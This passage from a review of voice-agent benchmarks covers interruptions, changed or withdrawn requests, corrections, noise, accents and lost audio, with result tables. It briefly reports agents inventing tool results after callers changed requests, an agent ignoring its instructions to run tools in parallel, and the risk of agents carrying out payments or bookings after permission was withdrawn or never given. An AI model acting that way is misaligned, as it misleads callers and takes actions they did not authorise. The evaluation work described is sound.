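In this part of their test, the caller makes five requests and the agent needs one tool for each. The tools take 60, 15, 5, 5 and 5 seconds, so some results arrive while other work is still in progress. The agent's instructions are to start independent tasks at the same time and to report each result promptly. He and colleagues wrote 20 such scenarios and ran each in four versions. In the first, the caller changes nothing. In the other three, the caller acts while tools are running:

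- She asks to hear one particular result first, for example whether a charging point is free because her car battery is low.
- She withdraws a request, perhaps because a relative has just given her the answer.
- She adds a sixth request, whose tool takes another 15 seconds.

The four versions share the same opening requests and tool times, which makes this a much cleaner comparison than the one in VAmoS Energy.

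He and colleagues score whether the agent carried out the change and whether it obtained and reported every result that was still wanted. Carrying out the change means giving the urgent result first, leaving out the withdrawn one, or reporting the added one. Five results are still wanted after a change of priority, four after a withdrawal and six after an addition. The table shows the percentage of the 20 scenarios in which the agent reported every required result, with the percentage in which it carried out the change in brackets.

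| Agent and date of version | No change | New priority | Request withdrawn | Request added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Live 1.0 (September 2026) | 90 | 85 (80) | 90 (40) | 55 (75) |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 (February 2026) | 85 | 80 (95) | 80 (90) | 75 (100) |
| GPT Realtime 2 (May 2026) | 85 | 75 (10) | 85 (95) | 65 (95) |
| Grok Voice 3.0 (October 2026) | 80 | 60 (35) | 65 (85) | 50 (100) |
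| Gemini 3.8 Live (September 2026) | 60 | 40 (75) | 50 (90) | 50 (100) |
| Average for reporting every result | 80 | 68 | 74 | 59 |

Of the midway changes, added requests caused the most failures. Three of the five agents reported the added result every time, and the other two did so at least 75% of the time. But on average the agents reported all six results in only 59% of cases, usually because they left out an earlier one.

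Having six results to report instead of five explains only a small part of this. If each result had the same independent chance of reaching the caller, a success rate of 80% with five results would imply about 77% with six. By the same reasoning, withdrawing a request, leaving four results, should have raised the rate to about 84%, but it fell to 74%. Changing the requests midway therefore seems to have lowered the success rate in itself. However, each scenario accounts for five percentage points of a single agent's rate, so small differences between agents mean little.

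He and colleagues also give a combined figure for all three kinds of change. The best agent, GPT Realtime 1.5, scores only 55% on it, which cannot be an average because its separate scores are 80%, 80% and 75%. They do not define the combined figure, but the numbers for all five agents are consistent with counting a scenario as a success only if the agent succeeds in all three changed versions of it. If that is right, the 55% measures consistency across different changes and does not mean that the best agent fails almost half of its calls.

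### Different agents, different failures

GPT-Live was good at reporting the results the caller still wanted, but it left out the result of a withdrawn request in only 40% of cases. GPT Realtime 2 handled withdrawals and additions well but almost never put the urgent result first. Grok Voice also did poorly on urgency.

The services that connect the models to the test cause some of this. Grok's service has to receive the results of all outstanding tools before it can be asked to speak about them, so a caller who asks for one urgent answer has to wait for the slowest tool. He and colleagues tried announcing Grok's results one at a time, but the announcements overlapped. The agent could still have reported the urgent result first, so the service explains the delay better than it explains the order.

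GPT Realtime 1.5 is the oldest of the five and handled changes best overall. It was also the only one that ran its tools one after another, against its instructions. This may have helped, because an agent can skip a task that has not started when the caller withdraws it, while an agent that has started everything at once has to suppress a result that is already on its way. He and colleagues did not test that explanation. Working in sequence also made GPT Realtime 1.5 slower. It took 37 seconds on average to start a tool in these calls, compared with five to seven seconds for the others.

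He and colleagues listened to the recordings and noticed that, after a caller changed a request, Grok and Gemini sometimes invented results for other tasks, in some cases before the tools had finished. They do not say how often. This is worse for a customer than an omission, because a caller who hears an invented answer about her refund has no reason to ask about it again.

In a separate set of calls, a single tool ran for 60 seconds while the caller asked twice how it was going, and the agents answered at least 92.5% of these questions. When a case needed one tool, the agents chose it and filled in its details correctly at the first attempt 97% to 100% of the time. When a case needed several, they got all of them right 64% to 89% of the time. Much of that drop is again due to small error rates compounding across tools. Gemini's 97% rate with one tool would give about 84% over five, and it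 actually scored 81%.

The task in Joi-Bench-Task is harder than most service calls in that the caller opens with five requests, which few people do. But it is easier in other ways, because there is no background noise, the tools always work, and the agent does not have to verify the caller. Only two of the six subject areas, retail and telecommunications, resemble customer service, while the others include cooking and help in the car.

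### Correcting a detail

A caller can also keep her request but change one detail of it. In the shortest form of this, she changes the detail within a single utterance, as the diner in OpenAI's example does with the date of the booking. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a test of tool use, includes such a change in 21 of its 100 scenarios. The agent has to put the second value into its tool call.

If the correction comes later in the conversation, the agent has to find the old value and replace it. *DuplexLedger* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,094 spoken sessions in Chinese and English. For each piece of speech, the agent should store a new fact, replace an old one, leave its memory as it is, or ignore what it heard. Twice per session, the tester asks for a value that the speaker may have revised. An answer is correct only if it gives the new value without also asserting the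 old one.

Li and colleagues tested five full-duplex research models. The best, Lychee-FD, answered 25.5% of these questions correctly. When asked to sum up everything that was true at the end of a session, no model covered more than 2.01% of the facts. Surprisingly, the models gave the old value in under 4% of cases. Most of the wrong answers apparently contained neither the old value nor the new one.

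These scores may be too low. The test software plays an interruption only if the model is speaking at the right moment, but it counts the questions either way, so some models may have been asked about corrections that were never played. A program marks the answers by matching words, and it could mark a correct answer wrong if the wording is unexpected. None of the five models is among the commercial agents that He and colleagues tested. A customer-service agent can also write a corrected address into the company's records, so it doesn't have to keep everything in memory.

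Li and colleagues gave one of the models a written ledger. A small additional program reads a transcript of the speech and decides whether to record each new fact. It replaces an earlier value only if it judges that the speaker is addressing the agent, has finished the thought and intends a change. For example, a caller who gives her new address and then says "My old address was 12 Oak Street" has not asked to change it back. In 219 sessions kept out of its training, the ledger raised the share of correct answers about revised values from 4.11% to 8.68%, which is still very low.

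### Withdrawing permission

A caller can correct what the agent should do, or change whether it is authorised to do it at all. For example, a customer might approve a $200 repair and then say, "Actually, hold off until I've spoken to my landlord." The amount and address are the same, but the agent no longer has permission to go ahead.

APEX-Voice, which Mathur and Manocha published in September 2026, tests whether agents doing professional work follow corrections and respect changes in authorisation, according to He and colleagues. Its caller chooses among recorded lines, so it can correct a detail or withdraw permission at a set stage of the job, using the same words with every agent.

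According to *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026), a survey of 136 studies, APEX-Voice counts a job as successful only if the final state, the process, the agent's actions and the finished product, such as a completed document, are all right. The separate checks on process and actions matter for authorisation. An agent might book a repair, hear the customer withdraw her approval, and cancel the booking. If it also booked the repair a second time after she withdrew her approval, and then cancelled that booking too, the final record would still look correct, and only the list of the agent's actions would show the unauthorised booking.

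Joi-Bench-Task does not go this far. It tests withdrawal only by what the agent tells the caller, so an agent that finished the unwanted task and kept quiet about it would pass. That matters a great deal if the task was to send a payment, though hardly at all if it was to look up the weather.

A customer who says "stop" while a payment is in progress may assume that she has stopped it, but Negi and colleagues point out that an agent can fall silent while the action it has begun continues. OpenAI tells developers that work GPT-Live hands to another model can also continue after the caller interrupts, and that the developer's own software decides whether to finish or cancel it. A test of the voice model alone would therefore miss part of the risk. Negi and colleagues examined two published reports on voice agents with tools, and neither included a test that interrupted an action in progress.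 They recommend that testers interrupt an action and then check whether it went through, whether the agent cancelled it, and whether the agent told the caller the truth.

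## Interruptions, and returning to the task afterwards

When Mei Patel cut in with "Jigsaw first", the agent stopped but did not answer, which τ-Voice counts as one success and one failure. After stopping, an agent has to deal with what the caller said and continue the task from the right place. An agent can be good at stopping but bad at recovering, or the reverse. In a comparison of five agents published in November 2026, the one that stopped fastest almost never went back to what it had been saying.

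### Stopping when the caller cuts in

Ray and colleagues measure the yield rate, which is the percentage of interruptions after which the agent falls silent within two seconds, and the yield latency, which is the time it takes to stop. The table gives their March 2026 results for calls with background noise and varied accents. The last column shows how often the agent responded when the caller finished a turn.

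| Agent and date of release | Yield rate | Yield latency | Turns answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT Realtime 1.5 (February 2026) | 100% | 0.42 s | 100% |
| xAI, Grok Voice Agent (December 2025) | 75% | 1.15 s | 91% |
| Google, Gemini Live 2.5 Flash Native Audio (December 2025) | 56% | 0.86 s | 81% |

Google's agent failed to stop within two seconds for 44% of interruptions. That limit is generous, since a caller can say about five words in two seconds. OpenAI's perfect score is less impressive because an agent can reach 100% by stopping at every sound, and this one also stopped for most coughs and most of the caller's remarks to other people.

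According to the survey by Negi and colleagues, the Full-Duplex-Bench series also began with the moment of interruption. The first version scores a model's response to an interruption, version 1.5 adds other overlapping speech, such as a remark to someone else in the room, and version 2 adds corrections over several turns. Version 3 tests tool use, and its "interruption rate" measures how often the agent speaks over the user. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* reports a rate of 13.5% for GPT-Realtime and 47.9% for Ultravox. Gemini Live 3.1 gave no response in 22 of the 100 scenarios.

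A voice assistant can score almost perfectly on the first version of Full-Duplex-Bench and still not know where it was interrupted. In *PACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a browser-based assistant on 200 of the benchmark's interruptions. It responded to all of them, and its answers scored 4.975 out of 5. They then interrupted the same assistant while it was reading out a list and asked, "Tell me more about this one." It talked about the right item in only 1 of 36 cases. Most interruptions in Full-Duplex-Bench change the subject ("can we talk about movies instead?"), so the assistant can answer them well without knowing where it had stopped.

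### Continuing a procedure from the right step

In many service calls, the agent verifies the caller, checks the account, processes the request and confirms the changes, in that order. The caller can interrupt during any of these stages. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that the company Boson AI published in June 2026, tests whether the agent's next response resumes the procedure at the correct step, addresses what the caller said and avoids repeating what the caller has already heard.

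The conversations cover ten business domains: business software, financial services, healthcare, telecommunications, online retail, travel, education, government, subscription media and professional services. In each domain, the agent has a list of stages to complete in order, with rules for skipping a stage, handling a failure and ending the call. The interruptions come partway through a stage, so the agent cannot recover just by starting the next one.

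In a government example, the agent phones Marisol Ortega to arrange an inspection of her storm-damaged home. While it is explaining that it will verify her case during the call, she interrupts to ask why, since she already sent everything with her application. The agent should start a new sentence instead of finishing the old one, and it must not sound defensive. It should give a reason, such as protecting her privacy, and then ask for her case number, full name and date of birth.

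That interruption is an objection, which calls for a different recovery from a murmur of agreement. Salimi and colleagues distinguish six types:

| Type | What the caller does | What the agent should do | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Adds a detail or asks a quick question | Address it, then resume with a new sentence | 81 |
| Impatient | Wants to skip an explanation | Skip it and move on | 84 |
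| Correction | Changes something she said earlier | Accept the new value and continue | 25 |
| Topic switch | Raises something unrelated | Deal with it, then return to the procedure | 73 |
| Filler | Says "mm-hm" | Continue the sentence from the exact point where it broke off | 60 |
| Pushback | Objects or refuses | Respond calmly and offer alternatives | 105 |

IHBench uses 45 conversations written by language models instead of live calls. These conversations contain 428 interruptions. At each one, the tested model receives its instructions and the conversation up to the exact word where the caller cut in, and produces one response. IHBench therefore cannot show whether the agent would have stopped speaking when interrupted. It also gives the agent a correct record of what the caller heard, which an agent on a real call may not have.

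Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, scores the responses in two ways. For task fulfilment, it compares each response with one from an older model, GPT-4o Audio, and picks whichever better does what should come next. A score of 50% means the two models are level. For recovery quality, it checks whether the response meets all of the two to four requirements written for that interruption. Resuming at the right step counts mainly towards task fulfilment, while answering the caller and not repeating things count mainly towards recovery quality.

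Salimi and colleagues tested 27 configurations of models, 17 of them closed and 10 with downloadable weights. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Task fulfilment | Recovery quality | Recovery after "mm-hm" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Realtime 2 (medium reasoning) | 72.8 | 62.4 | 19 |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 13 |
| GPT Realtime | 59.7 | 68.0 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (with reasoning) | 58.6 | 70.4 | 68 |
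| Gemini 3.1 Pro (with reasoning) | 58.2 | 64.9 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 41.9 | 61.1 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 12B (open weights, with reasoning) | 51.1 | 55.0 | 25 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B (open weights) | 30.4 | 67.6 | 46 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B (open weights) | 4.4 | 39.5 | 14 |

GPT Realtime 2 was best at advancing the task but only average at recovery. No model met all the recovery requirements much more than 70% of the time. The first two scores have margins of error of about four points either way, so the order of the leading models on recovery quality is uncertain.

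The models differed most after the simplest interruption, an "mm-hm" from the caller. The GPT models continued their sentence correctly 7% to 31% of the time, the Gemini 2.5 models 62% to 68%, and the newer Gemini 3 models only 13% to 32%. When the GPT models failed, they tended to start the sentence again, say something completely new, or thank the caller for following along. The requirement is strict, since people who break off mid-sentence often repeat a word or two before going on. An agent that correctly talks through the "mm-hm" also never needs to recover from it. The low scores matter for agents that stop when they should not, such as GPT Realtime 1.5. It stopped for almost every "mm-hmm" in τ-Voice and continued correctly only 13% of the time in IHBench.

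All models handled ordinary questions and changes of topic better than murmurs, and most of the closed ones handled them correctly at least three-quarters of the time. They had more difficulty with impatient callers. Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, skipped the explanation and moved on correctly in 69% of cases.

Salimi and colleagues also conclude that returning to the task gets harder as a conversation grows longer. Task fulfilment fell with length for 24 of the 26 configurations compared with GPT-4o Audio. At the average rate of decline, a model that starts level with GPT-4o Audio would win about 43% of comparisons ten turns later. The average open-weight model would win about 37%. But a lower score shows only that a model declined relative to GPT-4o Audio, which may itself have got better or worse over the same turns.

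Mishearing explains little of the best models' difficulty. When Salimi and colleagues gave six Gemini configurations the caller's words as text instead of audio, the scores barely changed. Open-weight models scored about eight points higher on task fulfilment with text, so mishearing explains part of their difficulty.

To check the scoring, human raters judged responses from five of the models. The automatic judge, GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with them on 75% of task comparisons and 71% of recovery verdicts, about as often as two human raters agreed with each other (72% and 73%). The human raters disagreed on more than a quarter of the cases, which suggests that many responses were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

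### Changing an answer that is already under way

Marisol Ortega's objection did not change what the agent had to find out, but callers often interrupt because they have just remembered something that makes the answer wrong. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that the data company Labelbox published in April, tests whether an agent takes this information into account when it comes in the middle of a reply.

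The first exchange has no interruption, so that the user can establish what they want. From the second exchange on, the user asks for something and then cuts in at a fixed delay after the agent starts to answer. The language model GPT-5.2 plans the conversation, and a second model, Gemini 3 Pro, writes the user's lines. Gemini writes the interruption before the agent has replied, so the words must make sense whatever the agent says. For example, the user might say that the budget has dropped and ask whether the recommendations change. A speech synthesiser produces all the audio beforehand so that delays in the test software don't change the timing of the interruption.

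Modi and colleagues sort the failures into three groups. In contextual inertia, the agent carries on as if the user had said nothing new. For example, one agent acknowledges that the user wants to avoid caffeine and then recommends a drink that contains it. In interruption amnesia, the agent loses an earlier requirement. One agent has been giving times in two time zones, but after an interruption it gives them in only one. In objective displacement, the agent deals with the interruption and abandons the original request. For example, a user asks for a comparison of regulations, interrupts to ask the agent to flag one more point, and never gets the comparison.

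Human reviewers wrote the requirements for each conversation, and a single missed requirement meant failure. Over 200 interrupted conversations, no model passed half:

| Model | Passed | Contextual inertia | Interruption amnesia | Objective displacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok Voice Agent | 48.5% | 42 | 39 | 16 |
| GPT-realtime (August 2025) | 45.0% | 29 | 45 | 35 |
| Amazon Nova Sonic 2 | 26.5% | 73 | 53 | 16 |
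| Gemini Live 2.5 Flash Native Audio | 16.5% | 38 | 65 | 64 |

Amazon's model most often failed to use the new information, while Google's, which answered Mei Patel's call, tended to drop the user's earlier request. These mistakes are nearly opposite, so making an agent give more weight to interruptions could fix the first and worsen the second. OpenAI, Google and xAI have all released newer voice models since the test.

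Some of these conversations would have been difficult even without an interruption. To find out how many, Modi and colleagues took 48 of them and delivered the same information after the agent had finished speaking. Failures across the four models fell 40%, from 92 to 55. If each model answered each conversation once, the failure rate fell from 48% to 29%. The interruptions caused many of the failures, but more than half remained without them.

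The true effect may be smaller than 40%. EchoChain includes only conversations that a model failed when interrupted, according to an automatic check. Some of those failures would probably have disappeared if the testers had rerun the same conversation with the same interruption. Because of this selection, the pass rates also describe hard cases and do not show how often interruptions cause failures in ordinary calls. EchoChain's agents also have no tools, and its users want things like interview practice and help with plans as well as customer support.

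### Finishing a report after a pause or a question

A caller may interrupt without changing her request. For example, a caller listening to the details of her order may ask the agent to wait while she answers the door, or ask about one of the items, and still want to hear the rest. Joi-Bench-Task, whose tests of changing requests appeared in the previous section, includes 20 such scenarios, each with a pause version and a question version.

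In these calls, a tool returns a five-item report, which the agent reads out. He and colleagues time the interruption by what has played aloud, using speech recognition to transcribe the agent's audio as it plays. For interruptions that are questions, a language model follows this transcript and triggers the caller when the agent reaches a chosen item. The question therefore comes at the same point in the report whether the agent speaks quickly or slowly. The simulated caller behaved as planned, and within the planned stage of the call, in 699 of the benchmark's 700 conversations, so badly timed interruptions cannot explain the results.

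The resumption rate is the percentage of cases in which the agent goes back to the unfinished report. Starting again from the beginning counts as a failure, and so does claiming to have finished. The omission rate is the share of items that the caller never hears in full:

omission rate = (expected items − delivered items) / expected items

If the caller hears two of five items before interrupting, and the agent resumes with the last one, the agent passes on resumption but has omitted two items, or 40%. The table gives the resumption and omission rates, first after a pause and then after a question. The last column gives the time from the start of the interruption until the agent stopped its report.

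| Agent | Resumed (pause / question) | Items omitted (pause / question) | Time to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Live 1.0 | 100% / 90% | 0% / 7% | 2.53 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 95% / 55% | 6% / 40% | 1.69 s |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 80% / 30% | 8% / 61% | 1.15 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% / 70% | 43% / 66% | 2.38 s |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 5% / 0% | 78% / 80% | 1.07 s |

On average, the agents resumed 74% of the time after a pause but only 49% after a question, though every agent answered the question. He et al. suggest that a pause signals more clearly that the caller wants the rest, whereas a question gives the agent something new to do. That is plausible, and outside a test a caller may not want the remaining items once her question is answered. But here the system prompt explicitly told the agents to resume, so they did not need to guess whether the caller wanted the rest.

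Across both versions, GPT-Live omitted 3.5% of the information, while the other four agents omitted between 23% and 79%. GPT-Live was also the slowest to stop speaking. Its average of 2.53 seconds exceeds τ-Voice's limit, though some of the difference may come from having to test it in real time. GPT Realtime 2 was the fastest to stop and almost never resumed. After a question, its callers heard an average of one of the five items.

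Gemini's failures are harder to notice because the agent would seem to the caller to have picked up where it left off. It went back to its report after 70% of the questions, yet callers missed 66% of the items. Even if callers missed four of the five items in every report it abandoned, the reports it resumed must have lacked about three of the five on average.

### What the agent has sent and what the caller has heard

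An agent can skip items in this way because a voice service sends speech ahead of playback. Suppose an agent is reading out five charges on a bill, at four seconds each. Nine seconds in, the caller interrupts to ask about the second charge. She has heard two charges and the start of the third, but the service has already sent four, and the software discards the part it has not played. If the agent's record of the conversation still contains all four, the agent will answer her question and continue with the fifth, so she never hears the rest of the third or any of the fourth. If the service had already sent all five, the agent might tell her that it had finished.

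Microsoft's *realtime audio reference* describes a command that developers can use to correct the record after an interruption. The developer's software sends the service the point at which playback stopped, for example 9,000 milliseconds. The service then deletes the rest of the reply from its record, along with the text the caller has not heard. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's Realtime service has the same command, whereas Google's Gemini Live keeps everything it has already sent and leaves the developer to stop the audio.

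That difference would fit Gemini's tendency to resume too far along. It may also help explain GPT-Live's low omission rate, if its speech reaches the caller at about the speed she hears it. He and colleagues say the gap between sent and played audio can make agents skip information, but they did not test how much of the omission it causes. It cannot be the only cause, because GPT Realtime 1.5 and GPT Realtime 2 use the same service, yet after a pause one resumed 80% of the time and the other 5%. The models themselves, or the different settings that He and colleagues gave them, must account for most of that difference.

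*PACE*, which Alibaba researchers published in August 2026, comes closer to a direct test. PACE is a program that runs between the caller's browser and the speech model, and it leaves the model unchanged. The browser continually reports how much of the reply it has played. After an interruption, PACE plays the model the last five seconds that the caller heard, then a spoken sentence beginning "That was what I heard before interrupting", then the caller's new words.

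Wang and colleagues tested this on 108 interrupted lists, such as the steps of a recipe. The caller cut in after 12, 16 or 20 seconds and asked to hear more about the current item, go on to the next one, or hear the current one again. When the software only stopped the reply, the assistant chose the right item in 25.0% of cases. With PACE, it chose the right item in 96.3% of cases and answered ordinary interruptions only about 0.06 seconds later.

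The large improvement does not prove that unheard speech caused all the earlier errors. In one case, the caller interrupted just as the assistant was introducing bananas and asked for more about "this one". Without PACE, the assistant asked which fruit she meant. If unheard speech had caused the error, the assistant would more likely have described a later fruit, so it seems to have lost its place altogether. Wang and colleagues tested a single speech model and did not compare PACE with the command that cuts the record. With ten seconds of replayed speech instead of five, accuracy fell to 65.7%, perhaps because the longer stretch contained more items that the caller could have meant.

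This error is most damaging to a company when it involves consent. Wang and colleagues describe a caller who hears "I can book 10am" and says "OK" after the agent has generated a change to 2 p.m. but before that change has played. The agent then books the 2 p.m. appointment, which she never accepted. They propose delaying any irreversible action until the caller's device has played the offer, but have not tested this. The safeguard would also be incomplete, because a caller may not have been listening to what her phone played.

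A test that scores only the agent's next reply could miss a wrong booking, because "You're all set" is a good answer to "OK" even if the booking is wrong. Negi and colleagues found 35 evaluations of recovery, nine of which check the resulting records or the agent's actions.

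## Noise, poor connections, accents and hesitant speech

An agent has to hear a request or correction accurately before it can act on it. Testers can make this difficult by adding noise and gaps to the caller's voice after the speech synthesiser has produced it. Accents and hesitations are harder to imitate because they have to be part of the speech itself.

### The telephone line

Even a clear telephone line removes part of the voice. Ray and colleagues synthesise the caller's speech at 24,000 samples per second, then convert it to G.711 μ-law, a telephone coding standard that uses only 8,000 samples per second. A digital recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so the conversion removes everything above 4,000 hertz. That includes much of the hiss that distinguishes an "s" from an "f", which is one reason people say "S for sugar" when spelling a name by telephone.

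G.711 also stores each sample in eight bits, which allow only 256 levels. The μ-law curve gives quiet sounds more than their share of those levels:

F(x) = sgn(x) · ln(1 + 255|x|) / ln(256)

Here x is the sample's height, from −1 to 1, and sgn(x) is its sign. A quiet sample at 1% of the maximum height maps to about 23% of the scale, so this encoding preserves soft consonants better than evenly spaced levels would.

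The τ-Voice software applies this conversion to its "clean" calls as well as its difficult ones, so its results do not measure how much telephone sound alone lowers an agent's performance.

### Noise at a set level

Testers set the loudness of a noise relative to the voice, using the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise)

Ray and colleagues mix in background noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, which gives the speech 10^1.5, or about 32, times the average power of the noise. The ratio drifts by up to 3 dB either way, so the speech has between about 16 and 63 times the power. Most people would notice noise at that level but could still follow the conversation.

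Sudden noises are much harsher. Car horns, sirens, barking dogs and ringing phones are added at signal-to-noise ratios from +10 to −5 dB. At −5 dB, the noise has about three times the power of the voice and can drown out a word. The software times these noises with a Poisson process, so they occur at random, once a minute on average, and a recent horn doesn't change the chance of another. It also muffles a fifth of the caller's utterances, as if she had moved away from the microphone.

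### Lost audio

Internet calls travel in small packets, and lost packets tend to cluster because a weak signal or a congested network lasts for a while. The Gilbert–Elliott model simulates these clusters by switching the line between a good state and a bad one. Dropping each packet independently would spread the losses too evenly.

In τ-Voice the good state loses nothing, the bad state has a 20% chance of loss, and the target is an average loss of 2%. If π is the share of time that the line is bad, then

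0.20 × π + 0 × (1 − π) = 0.02

so π is 0.10. Ray and colleagues set the average bad spell at 100 milliseconds. Since bad spells take up a tenth of the time, the good spells between them must average 900 milliseconds. A program that moves forward in steps of δ milliseconds gets this pattern by leaving the bad state with probability δ/100 at each step and the good state with probability δ/900.

Each drop removes 150 milliseconds of audio, which fits awkwardly with the other settings because it is longer than the average bad spell. The total loss depends on how often the program checks for a drop, which Ray and colleagues do not state. If it checked every 20 milliseconds, a common packet length, a three-minute call would have 9,000 checks and about 180 drops, which could remove as much as 27 seconds, or 15% of the call. If it checked once per 200-millisecond tick, there would be 900 checks and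 about 18 drops, removing 2.7 seconds, or 1.5%.

Mei Patel's call lasted about three minutes and had 12 drops, so the second reading is much closer. Those drops removed 1.8 seconds, or 1% of the audio. But a tick is twice as long as the average bad spell, so the line would rarely stay bad from one tick to the next and the losses would hardly cluster. Her call log is consistent with this, since its first seven drops are all at least 2.8 seconds apart. The simulated line apparently loses an occasional syllable, which is much easier to cope with than the broken speech of a caller in a lift.

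### What each difficulty costs

Ray and colleagues measured the difficulties separately on 114 shop tasks, in a type of comparison called an ablation. They began with clean calls, in which the caller has an American voice, never interrupts and has no noise around her, and then added one group of difficulties at a time. The noise group covers background sounds, sudden noises, muffling and lost audio. The turn-taking group covers interruptions, backchannels, coughs and remarks to other people.

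The table shows pass@1, the percentage of tasks each agent completed in a single attempt. The agents are again GPT Realtime 1.5, Grok Voice Agent and Gemini Live 2.5 Flash Native Audio, released between December 2025 and February 2026.

| Calls | OpenAI | xAI | Google | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 71 | 48 | 45 | 55 |
| Noise added | 67 | 46 | 40 | 51 |
| Accents added | 60 | 30 | 44 | 44 |
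| Turn-taking added | 57 | 52 | 33 | 47 |
| Everything added | 45 | 39 | 30 | 38 |

The average, calculated before rounding, falls by 4 points with noise, 7 with turn-taking, 10 with accents and 17 with everything together. These effects vary greatly between agents. With accents, xAI's agent loses more than a third of its successes, while Google's is hardly affected and has the most trouble with turn-taking.

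Some of these differences may be due to chance. One task is worth almost a percentage point, so the four-point difference for noise is about five tasks per agent. xAI's agent also did better with all the difficulties combined than with accents alone. Ray and colleagues suggest that noise and turn-taking partly compensate for the accents, but chance seems likelier, because it is hard to see how noise would help an agent understand an accent.

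The combined effect is more certain. Over two runs of the shop tasks, all the conditions together lowered success by 25 points for OpenAI's agent and by 13 each for Google's and xAI's, and statistical tests indicate that none of the three falls is likely to be due to chance. On airline and telephone-service tasks, success fell by 7 to 18 points for OpenAI's and xAI's agents and barely changed for Google's. The success rate of Google's agent had less far to fall, since it completed under a third of those tasks even in clean calls.

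The accent result needs the most caution, because Ray and colleagues changed more than the accent. They replaced two American voices with five others from the same speech synthesiser. Four have accents from Bangladesh, Sichuan, Senegal and Maharashtra, and the fifth is an American woman in her eighties. They also instructed the synthesiser to make the Bangladeshi voice slow and far away, and the Sichuan voice fast and distracted. An agent may therefore do worse with these callers because of the speed or distance rather than the accent. The synthesiser may also exaggerate an accent or get it wrong, and Ray and colleagues treat the finding as indicative. The finding is a good reason to test xAI's agent with real speakers, though it is weak evidence of how well the agent would perform with them.

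### How one wrong letter spoils a call

The shop's agent must find a caller's account before it can help them. Mei Patel spelled out eight letters of her name and five digits of her postal code, and a single wrong letter could have prevented all four changes she needed. If an agent recognized each of those 13 characters correctly 97% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get them all right in only 67% of calls (0.97^13). At 99% per character, it would succeed in 88%.

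An agent can ask again, and the τ-Voice instructions tell it to ask callers to spell their details whenever it can't identify them. But when Ray and colleagues reviewed failed calls, identifying the caller was still the main problem. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out, and under difficult conditions some agents went silent after several failed attempts.

Ray and colleagues looked at 48 failures on tasks that most of the agents had completed in clean calls but not in difficult ones. The first serious error was a mishearing in only 16 of them. In another 16, it was a mistake in the agent's reasoning, such as a wrong action or a forgotten request. Bad sound could have indirectly caused some of these reasoning mistakes, because an agent that has spent two minutes on a surname has a longer and more confusing conversation to keep track of.

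Bogavelli and colleagues found a similar link between recognising details correctly and completing tasks. Speech recognition is usually graded by word error rate, the proportion of words it gets wrong. One wrong character in a confirmation code barely changes that rate but makes the code useless for finding a booking. They therefore measured how often each pipeline's recogniser got names, dates and codes right. Across seven pipeline agents, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with task completion. Pipelines below 70% accuracy completed 37% of their tasks on average, compared with 60% for the rest.

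The text model matters too. Two of the seven used the same recogniser, Deepgram's Nova-3, but the one with GPT-5.4 as its text model completed 61% of tasks, while the one with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%.

### A French accent and a coffee shop

Unlike τ-Voice, Bogavelli and colleagues' benchmark EVA-Bench keeps the caller's personality the same when the accent changes. In one experiment, the researchers tested 12 agents on 90 scenarios from an airline, a healthcare employer's HR department and an IT help desk. Each agent handled every scenario three times with a French-accented caller, three times with coffee-shop noise, and three times with both. The researchers compared the results with five clean runs of the same scenario.

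The table shows the change in task completion, in percentage points, for the three speech-to-speech models and four of the seven pipelines. The second column gives completion on clean calls across all 213 benchmark scenarios.

| Agent | Clean calls | French accent | Coffee shop | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Realtime 1.5 | 74% | +4.1 | −5.5 | −9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 47% | −0.7 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
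| GPT-Realtime-mini | 35% | −3.9 | −4.3 | −3.2 |
| Scribe v2.2 + Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | −0.1 | −1.6 | −4.5 |
| Parakeet + Gemma 4 31B | 64% | −3.3 | −5.9 | −6.2 |
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 | 61% | −14.4 | −19.9 | −31.4 |
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4-mini | 47% | −12.1 | −18.7 | −31.3 |
| Average of three speech-to-speech models | 52% | −0.2 | −4.4 | −4.9 |
| Average of seven pipelines | 51% | −10.2 | −10.4 | −18.4 |

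On average, the two designs performed equally well in clean calls, but the pipelines' performance fell far more in difficult ones. This is probably because the pipelines pass recognition errors on to the text model, which would also explain why performance fell by almost the same amount in the two Nova-3 pipelines, even though they used different text models.

However, the pipelines with Scribe and Parakeet held up about as well as the speech-to-speech models, so an agent's design alone does not determine how well it holds up. The test also included two agents that feed sound directly into a language model and use a separate synthesiser for the reply. One of them, which used Gemini 3 Flash, lost 15 points with the French accent, while the pipeline that gave the same model a transcript from Scribe lost almost nothing. Scribe may have had an advantage, because ElevenLabs makes both that recogniser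 and the simulated caller's voice.

Noise harmed the speech-to-speech models mainly in how they handled the conversation, which a company would miss if it counted only finished tasks. With coffee-shop noise, GPT-Realtime 1.5 completed only slightly fewer tasks, but the share of its calls that met the benchmark's standard for timing, progress and brevity fell by 23 points.

Changing the voice may also have affected the results. Bogavelli and colleagues could not get the same synthetic voice in several accents, so their French caller is a different speaker from the standard one. Native French speakers told them informally that she sounded realistic, but the Parakeet pipeline's timing improved markedly when she called. Her pace or pauses are a more plausible explanation for this than her accent. The experiment also covers only one accent and one kind of noise, so its results may not carry over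 to an Indian accent or the noise of a building site.

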